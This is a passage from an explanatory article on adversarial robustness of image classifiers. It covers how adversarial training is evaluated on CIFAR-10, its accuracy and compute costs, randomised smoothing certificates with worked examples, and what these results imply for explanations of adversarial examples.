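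Their printed figures for CIFAR-10 give little support for this. Going from 10 to 50 PGD steps lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for MART, 0.6 for UIAT and 0.8 for HICAT. Switching from ten-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered it by 5.6 points for MART, 6.5 for UIAT and 7.3 for HICAT. HICAT still had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 54.56 per cent, but by this comparison ten-step PGD overstated its robustness more than that of the other two methods. These tests come from the paper that introduced HICAT, which gives the accuracies at 500 steps only as curves in a plot.

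### Costs and limits

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' wide network was 95.2 per cent accurate after ordinary training and 87.3 per cent accurate after training with PGD. The 94-layer network in Wang's re-test comes much closer to the accuracy that ordinary training gives, but it is much larger.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Wong and colleagues put the original PGD training time at about 83 hours and cut it to 69 minutes, mainly with general techniques for faster training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. Since then, larger networks and training sets have increased the computation needed for the best results.

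Adversarial training gives narrow protection because its objective covers only the perturbations the trainer specifies, usually those within a single l-infinity budget. Talluri describes how Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average robustness had improved.

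Adversarial training can also make networks less accurate on images altered in some ordinary ways. Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent correctly. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, however, adversarial training improves accuracy.

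Even the most robust networks also keep perceptual manifolds of much higher dimension than natural images, as Salvatore and colleagues found.

### Randomised smoothing

The robust accuracies above are all upper bounds that a better attack could lower. Randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, gives a lower bound that holds against any attack within an l2 budget.

The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and classifies each copy. The most common label wins. If the winning label has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, with p above one half, no perturbation with an l2 length below

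$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. As in the theorem on concentric spheres, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network labels 9,600 of 10,000 noisy copies "dog". Allowing for sampling error, the defender can be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the true probability of "dog" is at least 95 per cent. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so R is 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41.

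The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary. If 95 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the "dog" side, the image lies 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.41, from the boundary. An attacker who moves the image 0.3 straight towards the boundary leaves it 0.11 away, and "dog" still wins with about 67 per cent of the copies. Its share falls to half when the image has moved 0.41. The proof shows that no other shape of boundary with the same 95 per cent can make the share fall faster. The proof requires no assumptions about the network's gradient or the attacker's knowledge.

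Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over predictions on noisy copies of an input. It uses the size of the majority to certify a safe distance, within which changes to the input won't change the smoothed prediction. DiffPure also adds noise, and its users can also take a vote, but nobody derives a safe distance from that vote.

The certificate has several gaps:

- It covers l2 perturbations. To cover the whole l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the radius would have to be 1.74. With σ at 0.25, that would require the network to be wrong on no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion.
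- The sample limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the defender can certify only about 0.95 at the same level of confidence.
- It guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct. The network also has to recognise noisy images, so a larger σ extends the radius but costs accuracy.
- It needs thousands of runs of the network for each image.

Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the guarantees of certified defences, including smoothing, did not match the robustness measured for adversarial training. The software that computes certificates can also be wrong. Talluri cites a benchmark by He and colleagues that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

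### Consequences for the explanations

Like penalties on the input gradient, adversarial training shows that nearly linear parts alone don't make a network fragile. Catastrophic overfitting is further evidence that the loss isn't linear over the whole budget, since training against FGSM would otherwise work as well as training against PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM comes close to PGD only at smaller budgets.

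The theorems on two-layer networks cover training on unaltered examples. Adversarial training changes the loss, so its success doesn't contradict them. That success shows that gradient descent can reach far more robust weights when the loss penalizes errors on adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that implicit bias made the original networks fragile.

Adversarial training provides evidence against the argument that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable. If the distribution of photographs made them unavoidable at a perturbation size of 8/255, no network could be robust on about 74 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, the figure measured for trained networks. That figure is an upper bound because attacks can miss adversarial examples, but they would have to miss a great many for the argument to hold. Geometry could still limit robustness on the remaining images.

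The loss of clean accuracy fits the view that ordinary networks use useful but fragile features, some of which a robust network has to give up. It could also mean that the networks lack the capacity for the robust task, which is harder. The benefit of extra images could mean that robust features take more examples to learn, or that overfitting causes part of the fragility. Luo and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.9 to 10.4 points higher on training images than on test images, depending on the method, so adversarially trained networks do overfit.

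Superposition could explain the advantage of larger networks, because wider layers give features more room to avoid interfering with each other. But Mądry and colleagues' explanation, which is based on a more complicated boundary, predicts the same advantage, and comparing accuracies across network sizes can't distinguish between the two explanations.
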